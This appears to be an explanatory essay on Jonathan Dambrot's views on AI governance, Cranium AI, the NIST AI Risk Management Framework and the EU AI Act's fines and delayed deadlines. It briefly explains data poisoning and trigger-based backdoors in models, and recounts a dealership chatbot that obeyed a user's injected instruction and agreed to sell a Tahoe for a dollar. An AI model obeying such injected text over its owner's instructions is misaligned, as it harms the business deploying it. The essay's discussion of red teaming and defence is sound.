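# Jonathan Dambrot on enterprise AI governance, the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

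## Who Jonathan Dambrot is and how he links governance to security

Jonathan Dambrot is the chief executive and co-founder of Cranium AI, a company based near New York that sells software for securing and governing artificial intelligence in large organisations. He previously built a business that assessed the security of suppliers, then ran similar work at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Since 2023 he has argued in interviews and talks that companies adopt AI faster than they can control it. AI governance is the set of policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to decide which AI it uses, how it uses it and who is accountable for it. Dambrot holds that governance cannot work without security, and his company sells products for the problems he describes.

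Two documents come up constantly in this work. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023.

### From supplier risk to AI security

Dambrot spent most of his career in third-party risk management, the assessment of the risks a company takes on through its suppliers. For example, a bank may give customer records to a cloud host, a call centre and a printing firm. If one of them loses the records, the bank's customers suffer, so the bank asks each supplier how it protects data, checks the answers, and keeps checking until the contract ends.

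Dambrot started Prevalent, which sold software and services for third-party risk management, while he was studying for an MBA. According to KPMG's staff biography, *Jonathan Dambrot*, he sold the company to Insight Venture Partners at the end of 2016 and left it in January 2019. Insight's announcement, *Prevalent Raises $60 Million To Accelerate Its Leadership In Third-Party Risk Management*, described the deal as an investment, while Spring Mountain Capital, an earlier backer, announced its exit. After leaving Prevalent, Dambrot joined KPMG. He says he led third-party security there globally, but KPMG listed him as the US leader.

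Dambrot traces Cranium's origin to his job at KPMG. In *Navigating AI security and governance in 2024 with Jonathan Dambrot*, an interview with Infinum, a design agency that had worked on Cranium's product, he said that one KPMG client had tens of thousands of suppliers but could manage only about 500 manual assessments a year. At that rate, assessing 20,000 suppliers once would take 40 years. He said his team had built 16 machine-learning models that allowed it to do 50,000 assessments a day. These figures are his own, and he did not say how often the models' verdicts would have matched a human assessor's.

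The state of the models troubled Dambrot. They took in sensitive data from some of the world's largest companies, and clients used the results to make decisions about their supply chains. He remembers asking when somebody was going to secure all this and getting the reply "what do you mean?"

The idea for Cranium came out of this, and Dambrot pitched it to KPMG a couple of years before the company became independent. He wrote the business plan over a weekend, along with what he calls probably the worst pitch deck in history, and KPMG gave him a first $3 million. Cranium grew inside KPMG Studio, the firm's incubator for new businesses, and in March 2023 became the first company to leave it. KPMG's *Innovation leader in delivering trust and security to AI models* (2023) announced the move publicly that April. KPMG and the investor SYN Ventures both took minority stakes, so Dambrot's former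 employer also had a financial interest in Cranium's success. KPMG planned to sell its own AI security advice alongside Cranium's software.

### Why he thinks governance needs security

Dambrot begins his case by pointing out that data scientists, who built and ran AI models, had not been talking to security teams, who were busy looking after networks, laptops and passwords. In a 2023 episode of the podcast Category Visionaries, transcribed as *AI Security*, he recalled speaking to about 100 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives responsible for a company's information security) over a couple of years. He said he asked them how they could see what AI was running in their organisations, and none had a good answer.

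Dambrot was a founder sounding out possible customers rather than conducting a survey, so he may well have heard what he hoped to hear. But later figures from other sources point the same way. The newsletter CIOsurge reported findings from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that more than six in ten security practitioners could not see where AI models were in use and four in ten said their organisation had no formal policy for adopting AI. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* put half of organisations at the pilot stage with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other software) and about a quarter in full use, while security teams were catching up afterwards.

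A company cannot govern its use of AI if it doesn't know which models its staff are using. For example, if its AI committee forbids staff to put customer records into outside models, it needs a list of the models in use to check whether they obey. Dambrot adds that drawing up this list is harder than it sounds, because participants at the round tables he held with large companies often could not agree on what they meant by AI.

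Even a complete list doesn't show how a model behaves under attack, and Dambrot thinks AI differs from ordinary software in this respect. One threat he names is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into the data from which a model learns. In the supplier-assessment case, an attacker might get weak firms labelled as sound so that the model passes firms it should fail. Dambrot also warns of back doors. A model with a back door works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, then does what the attacker wants. An engineer can search a conventional program for suspicious code, but a trained model's hidden behaviour is spread across many numbers that nobody can simply read. SiliconANGLE's *AI models security startup Cranium spun out of KPMG Studio* (2023) lists two more attacks that Cranium was built to detect, evasion and inversion. Evasion means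 crafting an input to fool a finished model, and inversion means working back from a model's outputs to the data behind it.

Many companies cannot examine the AI models they use because they rent them. Dambrot calls such systems grey or black boxes because the customer sees the inputs and outputs but little or nothing of how the model was trained. This resembles his earlier work, since a company that rents a model has to check its supplier's assurances. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, which does not sell scanning software, takes a similar view. Its *Managing AI Risk* (2026) warned boards that many companies had relied on their traditional vendor policies for AI tools, and that these tools need tailored checks and contracts.

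His remedy is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before anybody else does. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to military and cybersecurity use, where it covered the search for problems in plans and organisations as well as machines. Dambrot compares the older practice to penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system and then write a report. With AI, the testers must also consider the data, the model and whatever connects them. A chatbot that looks up company documents before answering, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, may leak those documents, whereas applicants may learn to fool a model that only scores loan applications. Dambrot therefore wants security and AI specialists to work together. To build such a team, Cranium hired Josh Harguess and others from MITRE, the American non-profit behind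 ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The final report links this testing to governance. If a company's policy forbids its chatbot to reveal one customer's details to another, a red team can try fifty ways of making it do so and record each attempt. An auditor can then examine that record as well as the policy. Cranium markets its testing this way. CDO Magazine listed "audit-ready evidence" of red teaming among the features of one Cranium product. Another, described in Help Net Security's *Cranium introduces AI red teaming platform* (2025), lets testers upload their findings so that engineers can reproduce the fault.

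However, while a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed attack proves only that these testers did not find one using these methods. A governance committee would therefore be wrong to treat a clean report as proof that the system is safe.

In recent years Dambrot has put less stress on finding AI and more on controlling it at speed. *AI Governance in the Agentic Era* (getAbstract, 2025), a summary of a talk he gave with Kelly Combs of KPMG, includes the complaint that AI steering committees often cannot enforce their policies once systems are live. He said again in August 2026 that adoption was outpacing governance, when launching a service in which outside analysts run a client's AI controls day to day (Lagonsin, 2026, *Istari launches AI security managed operations with Cranium*). *AI Proofing the Board and the C-Suite* (Pearlson, 2025), a position paper from MIT, supports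 the complaint about pace from outside the industry, observing that boards exercise oversight every quarter while AI development moves week by week.

### What Cranium sells, and what Dambrot's list leaves out

On the 2023 podcast Dambrot divided AI security into four areas: finding the AI in use, watching for attacks on it, complying with the rules, and checking suppliers. Cranium had a product for each, including the AI Card, a document that summarises a system's security and compliance for customers and regulators. He says the products grew out of conversations with large companies about what they lacked, which is plausible, though any founder would say the same. The four problems are real, but the match with Cranium's products means that his list of what matters in AI governance is limited to what a software company can build.

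The four areas leave out ethical use (whether a company should apply AI to a given purpose at all) and explainability (the ability to say why a model produced a particular result). These are large omissions, because a hiring model can be listed in the inventory, free of back doors and recently red-teamed, and still reject people for bad reasons that nobody in the company can state.

### The dollar Chevrolet and the Air Canada refund

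Dambrot believes that people trust AI much more than they admit. In the Infinum interview, he described an experiment in which people followed a robot through a smoke-filled building, past the exit signs, even though it had got lost a little earlier.

The first was a Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot, he said, "basically sold a car for a dollar", although no sale took place. In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, in California, noticed that the chat window ran on ChatGPT and got it to write computer code. Screenshots spread, and others joined in. According to VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1*, the developer Chris Bakke told the chatbot to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, "no takesies backsies", and then offered a dollar for a 2024 Tahoe with a list price from $58,195. The chatbot accepted. Business Insider's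 *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) noted that the deal was not legally binding, and the enthusiast site GM-Trucks, in *Chevy Dealer Chatbot Sells $80K Tahoe for $1*, reported that the dealership did not honour it.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, removed it from the dealer's site, but its chief executive considered the affair a success. Horwitz (2023) wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that people made 3,000 attempts to get the chatbot to say silly things, and that 99% failed. About thirty therefore succeeded, and one was enough to expose the dealer to ridicule. Horwitz also told Business Insider that the chatbot never disclosed confidential data.

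Air Canada's case did cost the company money, though not much. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a legal claim.

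Dambrot says the refund policy was "completely hallucinated" and that a judge told the airline to live by it. The decision-maker was in fact a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award compensated one passenger for relying on a wrong answer and did not oblige Air Canada to adopt the policy. The evidence also doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, and Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it may have been an older system following a badly written script.

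Dambrot is right about who pays, which is what matters most to other companies. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument remarkable, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Neither story involves poisoned data, a back door or a stolen record. In Air Canada's case, a customer asked the chatbot a routine question, and either the airline had made nobody responsible for ensuring that the answer matched its own rules, or that person had not done the job. Nobody attacked the chatbot, so this was not a security failure in any ordinary sense. Business Law Today concluded that companies remain liable for their AI tools and need adequate internal policies for them.

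The Watsonville case is more mixed. Bakke did use an attack that security specialists call prompt injection, in which text overrides the instructions a system's owner has given it. A red team would very likely have found the weakness before the public did, but it is unclear whose job it was to order that test. General Motors contacted The Autopian, which published *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*, to stress that individual dealers had signed up for the tool themselves. The dealer had bought it from Fullpath, which had built it on OpenAI's model. Dambrot spent his years at Prevalent and KPMG trying to get companies to examine chains of suppliers like this one, and the chain supports his argument better than the $1 Tahoe does.

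His two examples are good evidence that companies let customers use AI without deciding who checks it, but weaker evidence for buying protection against the more exotic attacks on his list. At Air Canada, an employee could have caught the mistake by checking the bereavement page.

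## Setting up AI governance inside a company with the NIST framework

A company that wants to avoid Air Canada's position has to decide in advance who checks its AI and against what standards. In the 2024 interview with Infinum, the host, Chris Bradshaw, asked what a hypothetical bank should do first if it wants to use AI securely and legally.

Dambrot said the bank should first agree on what it means by AI. It should then decide what it will and will not do with AI, turn those decisions into a policy, and set up a governance team. It should buy or build tools only after that. Earlier in the interview, he had described such a team as having people from AI, security, compliance, legal and privacy.

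The order makes sense. Suppose the bank's lending department has scored applicants with a statistical formula for fifteen years and doesn't think of it as AI. If the bank asks every department to list its AI before defining the term, lending will leave the formula off the list and nobody will apply the policy to it. Another point in Dambrot's favour is that the first four steps require little more than meetings, and Cranium's software comes in only at the fifth.

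Dambrot warned that companies slow to adopt AI would fall behind, and that adopting it with a weak design was almost as bad as adopting it slowly. Infinum surveyed companies and found that 73% felt unprepared to fit AI tools into their operations. According to Infinum's *AI Security and Governance*, Dambrot put the true figure closer to 90%, though that looks like a guess.

### What NIST asks for

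Dambrot complained that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, gave organisations too little guidance. The Blueprint is a non-binding statement of five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms. His criticism is fair when applied to the principles alone, since a bank that accepts all five still has to work out who tests its credit model and when. The White House did attach a technical companion with practical steps, but it organised the Blueprint around the rights of the public rather than the jobs of people inside a company.

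The NIST framework, which came out less than four months later, is closer to what he wanted. It divides the work into four functions and lists 72 outcomes under them. Govern covers the whole company, including its policies, its inventory of AI systems and who is responsible for what. The other three apply to each system. Map means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, so that the company can decide whether to go ahead. Measure means testing the system for those risks, before release and regularly afterwards. Manage means acting on the results by fixing the system, accepting the risk or switching the system off.

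NIST says the framework's actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps, and it lets companies choose the parts that suit their resources. But it expects most of them to put Govern in place and then go on to Map.

Dambrot's five steps correspond roughly to NIST's guidance as follows. Some of the matches come from the Playbook, NIST's companion guide, which suggests ways to reach each outcome.

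| Dambrot's step | Closest match in NIST's guidance | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Agree what AI means | Define key terms in the risk policy | Govern |
| Decide what to do and not do | Set a risk tolerance; decide whether each system should go ahead | Govern, Map |
| Write a policy | Put clear policies and procedures in place | Govern |
| Form a team across departments | Document roles; involve people from different disciplines | Govern |
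| Buy or build tools | Keep an inventory; test and monitor systems | Govern, Measure |

Most of Dambrot's five steps fall under the NIST framework's Govern function. That is reasonable, since he was asked about a first step, but the bank could complete four of the five without examining a model. What it examines after that depends on which tools it buys.

### A credit-scoring model

Suppose the bank wants a model that estimates how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default. (The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to credit scoring, but NIST's questions are useful wherever the bank operates.)

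Under Map, the bank writes down what the model is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. The bank loses money if the model approves someone who defaults. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may lose the chance to buy a car and, with it, a job. NIST wants companies to record harms like this as well as their own losses. The bank also notes the model's limits, such as that it learned from personal loans and may not work for small businesses, and lists any outside components, such as a credit bureau's data. It should then know enough to decide whether to build the model.

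Under Measure, the bank runs the model on, say, 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The model might separate good borrowers from bad ones well overall, yet refuse 12% of the self-employed people who repaid and only 4% of the employees who did. A security scan would not show this gap, so the bank has to test for unfairness to find it. NIST lists thirteen outcomes for evaluating a system, and only one explicitly concerns security. Separate ones cover fairness, privacy, reliability and the ability to explain the model.

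Under Manage, the bank decides what to do about the gap. It could retrain the model, send self-employed applicants to a loan officer, or accept the difference and record why. NIST also wants companies to make somebody responsible for shutting down a system that doesn't work as intended, and to give people a way to appeal its results. The bank therefore needs to know who can turn the model off outside office hours, how loan officers will decide cases while it is off, and whom a refused applicant can call.

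Dambrot's sequence has no step for appeals or for shutting a system down. He also did not name the lending staff among those who should be on the governance team, although they know more than anyone else in the bank about how to recognize a good borrower.

A large American bank would already have procedures for much of this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by experts who understand it, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. Under the guidance, banks should normally validate a model before first using it, even if they bought it from a vendor.

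This guidance is weaker than it may sound. The regulators intend it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The bank therefore has an established method for its scoring model but much less guidance for a customer chatbot, where Dambrot's advice to start with definitions and a policy is more useful. For the chatbot, it could also use a profile for generative AI, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists as a July 2024 addition.

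According to getAbstract, Dambrot argued in his 2025 talk with Kelly Combs that companies should speed this work up by cataloguing the components of their AI systems as reusable assets, so that staff can recognise a risk they have already assessed. This would save the bank a lot of work on, say, a document reader that twenty systems share. Reusing an earlier assessment is riskier for the scoring model, because much of the danger depends on how the bank uses the model. The US regulators also warn that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

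### Who should answer for the model

An audience member at the 2024 interview asked who in a company should have the final say over its language models. Dambrot replied that in large enterprises the CISO leads AI governance about half the time. Otherwise, he said, it falls to a head of AI, somebody in risk or privacy, or some combination of them. He gave no data. He had spent years talking to CISOs and his company sells to them, so CISOs may well lead AI governance more often at the companies he knows than at others.

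There is a decent case for having the CISO lead AI governance. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that many answers to privacy questions about AI depend on controls close to the CISO's work, such as access management, logging and incident response. KPMG describes NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI as recognition that AI is a cybersecurity governance concern. Deloitte found that 80% of automation leaders planned to invest faster in AI agents, while only 21% of organisations reported mature governance of them. A company whose governance lags behind its investment might sensibly turn to an executive who already has staff and monitoring tools. Dambrot's view that governance cannot work without security also supports choosing the CISO.

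The argument against putting CISOs in charge of AI governance is that the job is too big. Hollis (2025), in *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*, written for the research firm Gartner, argues that companies often expect more of CISOs than the role covers, and that CISOs should influence AI governance without taking on all of it.

The scoring model supports Hollis's view. A CISO can find out whether somebody tampered with the training data, but has no special competence in lending and no authority to decide whether the bank should keep refusing 12% of reliable self-employed borrowers. It is better for the CISO to run the security controls and for the executive in charge of lending to be accountable for the model.

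Dambrot said in 2024 that Cranium's AI security, product and research teams all reported to Josh Harguess, which seems to put the people who build the product and the people who test it by attacking it under one manager. NIST suggests in its Playbook managing development and testing separately, so that testers can force a correction. A start-up may not have enough managers for this, and NIST accepts that smaller organisations may find separate lines of defence impractical, but a bank has enough managers to separate the two.

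Dambrot appears to have said almost nothing in public about boards of directors. The closest he comes is a remark in the 2023 podcast *AI Security* that he talks to "directors at organizations who now have to think about these things". In an American company a director may be a middle manager, so we can't infer his views on boards from this remark.

Under the NIST framework's Govern function, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and using AI, and NIST counts the board among those responsible for governance. The Playbook suggests that leaders declare how much risk they will accept and give the people managing it enough power and money. It mentions board committees for AI only as an option. American directors may have less choice about oversight itself. *AI in the Boardroom*, by the US law firm Fenwick, advises that their legal duties extend to putting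 AI governance in place and monitoring it, particularly where AI is critical to the business.

The bank's board could set a limit on the gap in wrongful refusals between groups of applicants, and ask for the measured gap every quarter. Directors would not need to know how the model works. Fortune (2026) describes the difficulty that directors now face in overseeing systems that work by probability. A limit would also help with this, because it allows for some errors.

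### What the AI Card can show

Cranium launched its AI Card in June 2023, five months after NIST published the framework. Cranium mapped the card to the framework's objectives and fills in part of the card automatically. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the card also covered the EU AI Act, which was still a draft, and Cranium promised that users would always be a step ahead in meeting their obligations. Dambrot said on the podcast that the card let organisations "automate the compliance" of their AI systems, including compliance with the organisations' own rules.

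For the scoring model, software of this kind could plausibly collect the version in use, the sources of its data, the date of the last security test and the name of its owner. That would spare staff some tedious work, and the record would probably stay more accurate than a form filled in once a year. But software cannot determine whether the named owner has the power to stop the model, or whether 12% against 4% is acceptable. NIST's wording makes this easy to overlook, because under many of the outcomes a company only has to evaluate something and document the result. The bank could truthfully tick the fairness entry even if the model did badly on the test.

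"Compliance" is also the wrong word for the NIST part of the card, because the framework is voluntary and NIST sets no pass mark and certifies nobody. Companies may choose among the framework's 72 outcomes, so two banks could both give customers a card that maps to the framework even if one had worked through all 72 and the other through 15. Even the first bank could not point to proof that its work had been effective, because in 2023 NIST put off evaluating the framework's effectiveness.

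A mapping is more useful inside the company. NIST suggests that a company describe how it manages AI risk now (a Current Profile) and how it wants to manage it (a Target Profile), then plan how to close the gaps. An AI Card could supply much of the Current Profile if it shows blank items as clearly as ticked ones, but a company that uses the card to reassure a customer has good reason to play down the blanks.

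### A framework under revision

NIST is revising the framework, so anyone who relies on such a card should check which version it uses. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress, and no new version seems to have come out since. NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

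The four functions will probably remain, since the order concerns particular subjects and not the framework's structure. The part of Govern on workforce diversity and inclusion is the most likely to change. The entry on fairness and bias is not on the White House's list, but its wording may change because NIST defines fairness partly in terms of equity. The bank needs that entry for its self-employed applicants, and should keep the test even if NIST revises or removes the entry.

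In the 2024 interview, Dambrot said Cranium sat on a NIST consortium of about 200 companies that was thinking about standards. This was the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and Cranium AI is on the member list from NIST (2024). NIST set up the consortium after publishing version 1.0 of the framework, so membership gave Cranium no role in writing that version. Membership also does not mean that NIST has approved a company's products.

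In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption, and required existing members to sign an amendment. NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, does not include Cranium, although it includes Credo AI and Holistic AI, which also sell AI governance software. NIST gives no reason, and Cranium may not have signed the amendment. If Cranium has left, it will not take part in a task group that is writing standard templates for documenting AI models and systems. Those templates could compete with the AI Card.

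## Preparing for the EU AI Act: the Dublin hub and the delayed deadlines

The NIST framework is voluntary, but a company that ignores the EU AI Act can be fined tens of millions of euros. Dambrot bases his case for preparing early on these fines. In the 2024 interview with Infinum, he compared the Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. He said most organisations put a great deal of work into the GDPR, but many started only after it had taken effect and so fell behind. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover and the AI Act up to 7%, which he called "almost double".

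Dambrot gave no figures for late compliance, though the flood of privacy emails in May 2018 makes the claim easy to believe. His argument also assumes that the deadline will stay fixed, as the GDPR's did, but the AI Act's most important deadline was delayed.

### The hub in Dublin

Cranium, KPMG and Microsoft launched the EU AI Hub on 16 May 2024, two months after the European Parliament approved the Act. Dambrot says KPMG's Irish firm wanted to build the service and that Cranium and Microsoft supported it. KPMG put the hub in its Dublin innovation centre, which it set up in 2021, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG Ireland opens new Dublin AI hub* (2024). KPMG also promised 200 new jobs over three years in AI, risk, regulatory services and cybersecurity.

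The hub is mainly a consulting service. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG, Microsoft Eye Market for Company Compliance With EU AI Act* (2024) reported that the hub would help companies list their AI systems, assess the risks, adjust the systems to comply with the law, and watch for changes that might bring new duties. KPMG supplied consultants and its own framework for trustworthy AI, and Cranium supplied its software. Microsoft's role is the least clear, because the launch announcement mentions little beyond its AI technologies and its experience with responsible practice.

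In the announcement from Cranium (2024), Dambrot said his company's software draws up an AI bill of materials for a client, which is an inventory of what makes up an AI system. It then produces a risk report and a gap analysis, which compares what the client has in place with what the law requires. For a bank's credit-scoring model, the inventory might list where the training data came from, the risk report might show that nobody has checked that data for tampering, and the gap analysis might show that the bank has no written procedure for human oversight.

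The quality of a gap analysis depends on what the software compares the client with. In Cranium's announcement, Dambrot said it was "our own EU AI Act framework". A week later, a nearly identical quotation appeared in an advertising feature that KPMG (2024) paid for in The Irish Times, but the comparison was now with "the EU AI Act and other international AI frameworks". The first version is more exact, because Cranium had written its own interpretation of a law that the EU had not yet formally published and for which no technical standards existed. A client could therefore close every gap the software found and still not meet the Act's requirements.

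Most of the detail about how the hub would work came from Daniel Christman, Cranium's director of AI programs, not Dambrot. Jackson (2024) reported in *How to Prepare Your Business for the EU AI Act* that Christman did not know how long a client would take to comply, but hoped it would be much faster than working alone. Christman said basic advice would cost little or nothing, and clients would pay more for intensive help and software. He thought companies' main difficulty was listing all their AI, including what came inside other firms' products. In *Playing by the Rules*, an article about the launch on the news site Techstrong.ai, he predicted more hubs for the United States, the Asia-Pacific region and particular industries such as finance.

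Little is publicly known about what the hub has done since. KPMG in Ireland's overview of its services, updated in August 2026, lists AI governance, responsible AI and help with regulatory readiness, but doesn't mention the hub. This is only weak evidence that the hub has closed, because KPMG may have merged the work into its ordinary consulting. KPMG gave itself three years, until spring 2027, to fill the 200 jobs, and it is unclear how many it has filled.

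### Whom the Act covers

Dambrot tends to describe the reach of AI laws in terms of citizens. He told Infinum that every country is now concerned about where companies build AI, how it enters the country and which citizens' data it affects.

*Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets out who the Act covers, and citizenship plays no part in it. The Act covers providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name, if they put the system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are located. It also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use AI professionally, if they are based or located in the EU. Providers and deployers elsewhere fall under the Act if the output of their system is "used in the Union".

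A bank that sorted its AI systems by its customers' nationality would misidentify which ones the EU AI Act covers. The Act doesn't apply if a New York bank uses its scoring model on a French citizen who lives in Chicago and wants a loan there. It does apply if the bank's Lyon branch uses the model on a Brazilian who lives in Lyon. It also applies if staff in New York run the model and send the score to colleagues in Dublin, who use it to decide on a loan.

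*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), an article in the journal Data Protection Ireland, points out that the Act's introductory recitals refer to AI output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. If an American consultancy used AI to write a report for a client in Boston, and the client forwarded it to an office in Madrid, Article 2 could cover the consultancy even if it never meant to do business in Europe. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a cautious company would keep track of where its output goes.

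A system can fall within the Act's scope and carry few duties. The bank's spam filter and its scoring model may both be in scope, but only the scoring model is in the high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties short of a ban.

### What a breach can cost

The 7% in Dambrot's warning applies only to practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII* sets the maximum fine for these at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches, including failure to meet the duties for high-risk systems, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same 3% limit for providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. A company that gives the authorities incorrect information risks a fine of up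 to €7.5 million or 1%.

For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentages give the higher figure in every case:

| Breach | Share of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practice | 7% | €140 million |
| GDPR: most serious breaches | 4% | €80 million |
| AI Act: most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | 3% | €60 million |
| AI Act: incorrect information | 1% | €20 million |

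A bank of this size would risk a €60 million fine over its scoring model, because credit scoring is high-risk but legal. That is less than half the sum Dambrot's figure suggests, and below the GDPR's top fine. His "almost double" is correct for the two laws' top rates but misleading for a company that doesn't plan to do anything banned. But the GDPR also has a lower tier, of 2%, for failings such as poor record-keeping, so the AI Act is harsher when corresponding tiers are compared.

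For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sums are higher than the percentages of turnover. A company with a turnover of €200 million could in principle pay €15 million for an ordinary breach, which is 7.5% of its turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act instead applies whichever figure is lower. The 2026 amendments extend this rule, except for banned practices, to a new class of "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum for an ordinary breach falls from €15 million to €3 million.

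### How the deadlines moved

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. Under the original timetable, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces, the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as credit and hiring would have begun on 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices, a year later.

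The standards that were meant to tell companies how to comply ran late, and so did the national authorities that were meant to supervise them. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the EU institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk deadline. This law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the first group of high-risk duties by sixteen months and the second by a year, and left most of the Act's other dates alone:

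| Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Obey the original bans; support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Meet the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Meet most remaining rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Obey new bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; mark the output of older content generators as AI-made |
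| 2 December 2027 | Meet high-risk duties in areas such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Meet high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

After 2 December 2026, only the high-risk duties in the last two rows will not yet apply. The Omnibus also weakened the duty on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they have to take steps to support it and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

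The exemption for older systems may matter as much as the new dates. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the high-risk duties start, the duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. A bank that puts its scoring model into use in November 2027 and never significantly changes the model's design could avoid them indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

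This creates a bad incentive. The scoring model that wrongly refuses more self-employed applicants than employees stays outside the Act if the bank leaves it alone, but may come under the Act if the bank redesigns it to close the gap. Simple retraining may not count as a significant change, though a cautious lawyer could still advise the bank not to touch the model.

### Whether early preparation still pays

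Companies that did nothing about the Act's high-risk duties were better off than those that prepared early. A bank that took Dambrot's advice in May 2024 and aimed for August 2026 was ready sixteen months too soon. It also had to work from a guess at what the standards would require, such as Cranium's framework, and may have to redo some of the work when the standards appear. A manufacturer of industrial machines may have wasted more work, because the Omnibus moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the rules for that sector.

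DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, made a version of this argument before the delay passed. Its *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) warned that standards would not be ready and that "businesses cannot comply without the missing pieces". The association has an interest in lighter rules, but the EU gave much the same reasons when it adopted the delay.

However, a company doesn't need a standard to list its AI systems. The bank must already comply with the bans and ensure that its chatbots identify themselves to customers, and it can't check either without knowing what AI it runs. If Christman is right that the inventory is the hardest part, a company that hasn't started one has less time than the new dates suggest.

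The people affected by these systems have no reason to welcome the delay either. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by a network of European digital rights groups, objects that companies can now use harmful systems for longer without the Act's safeguards on risk management, documentation and human oversight. A self-employed applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses in 2026 is harmed even though the bank's duty doesn't start until 2027. The bank also loses a good customer, so it has reason to test for the gap now.

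Dambrot's advice is therefore sounder than the reason he gave for it. Fear of a 7% fine was never a good reason for most companies to hurry, and the delay has also removed the immediate risk of a 3% fine over high-risk systems. The inventory and tests of systems that could hurt people are still worth doing early. Detailed gap analysis can wait until the standards are closer to final, except for duties that already apply. This is a mixed result for Cranium, because the first step of its process is still useful but the last goes out of date fastest.

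### Rules that differ between countries and US states

Although his company sells compliance software, Dambrot worries about regulation. When the host of the podcast *AI Security* asked whether regulators might kill innovation, he answered "absolutely" and said the problem was "lumpy" regulation. He feared that US states would each write their own AI rules, as they had done with privacy, and that companies would face inconsistent requirements. He also said that India had publicly ruled out regulating AI because it thought rules would hold back innovation. He suggested that a company building a new AI system would probably go somewhere with fewer rules.

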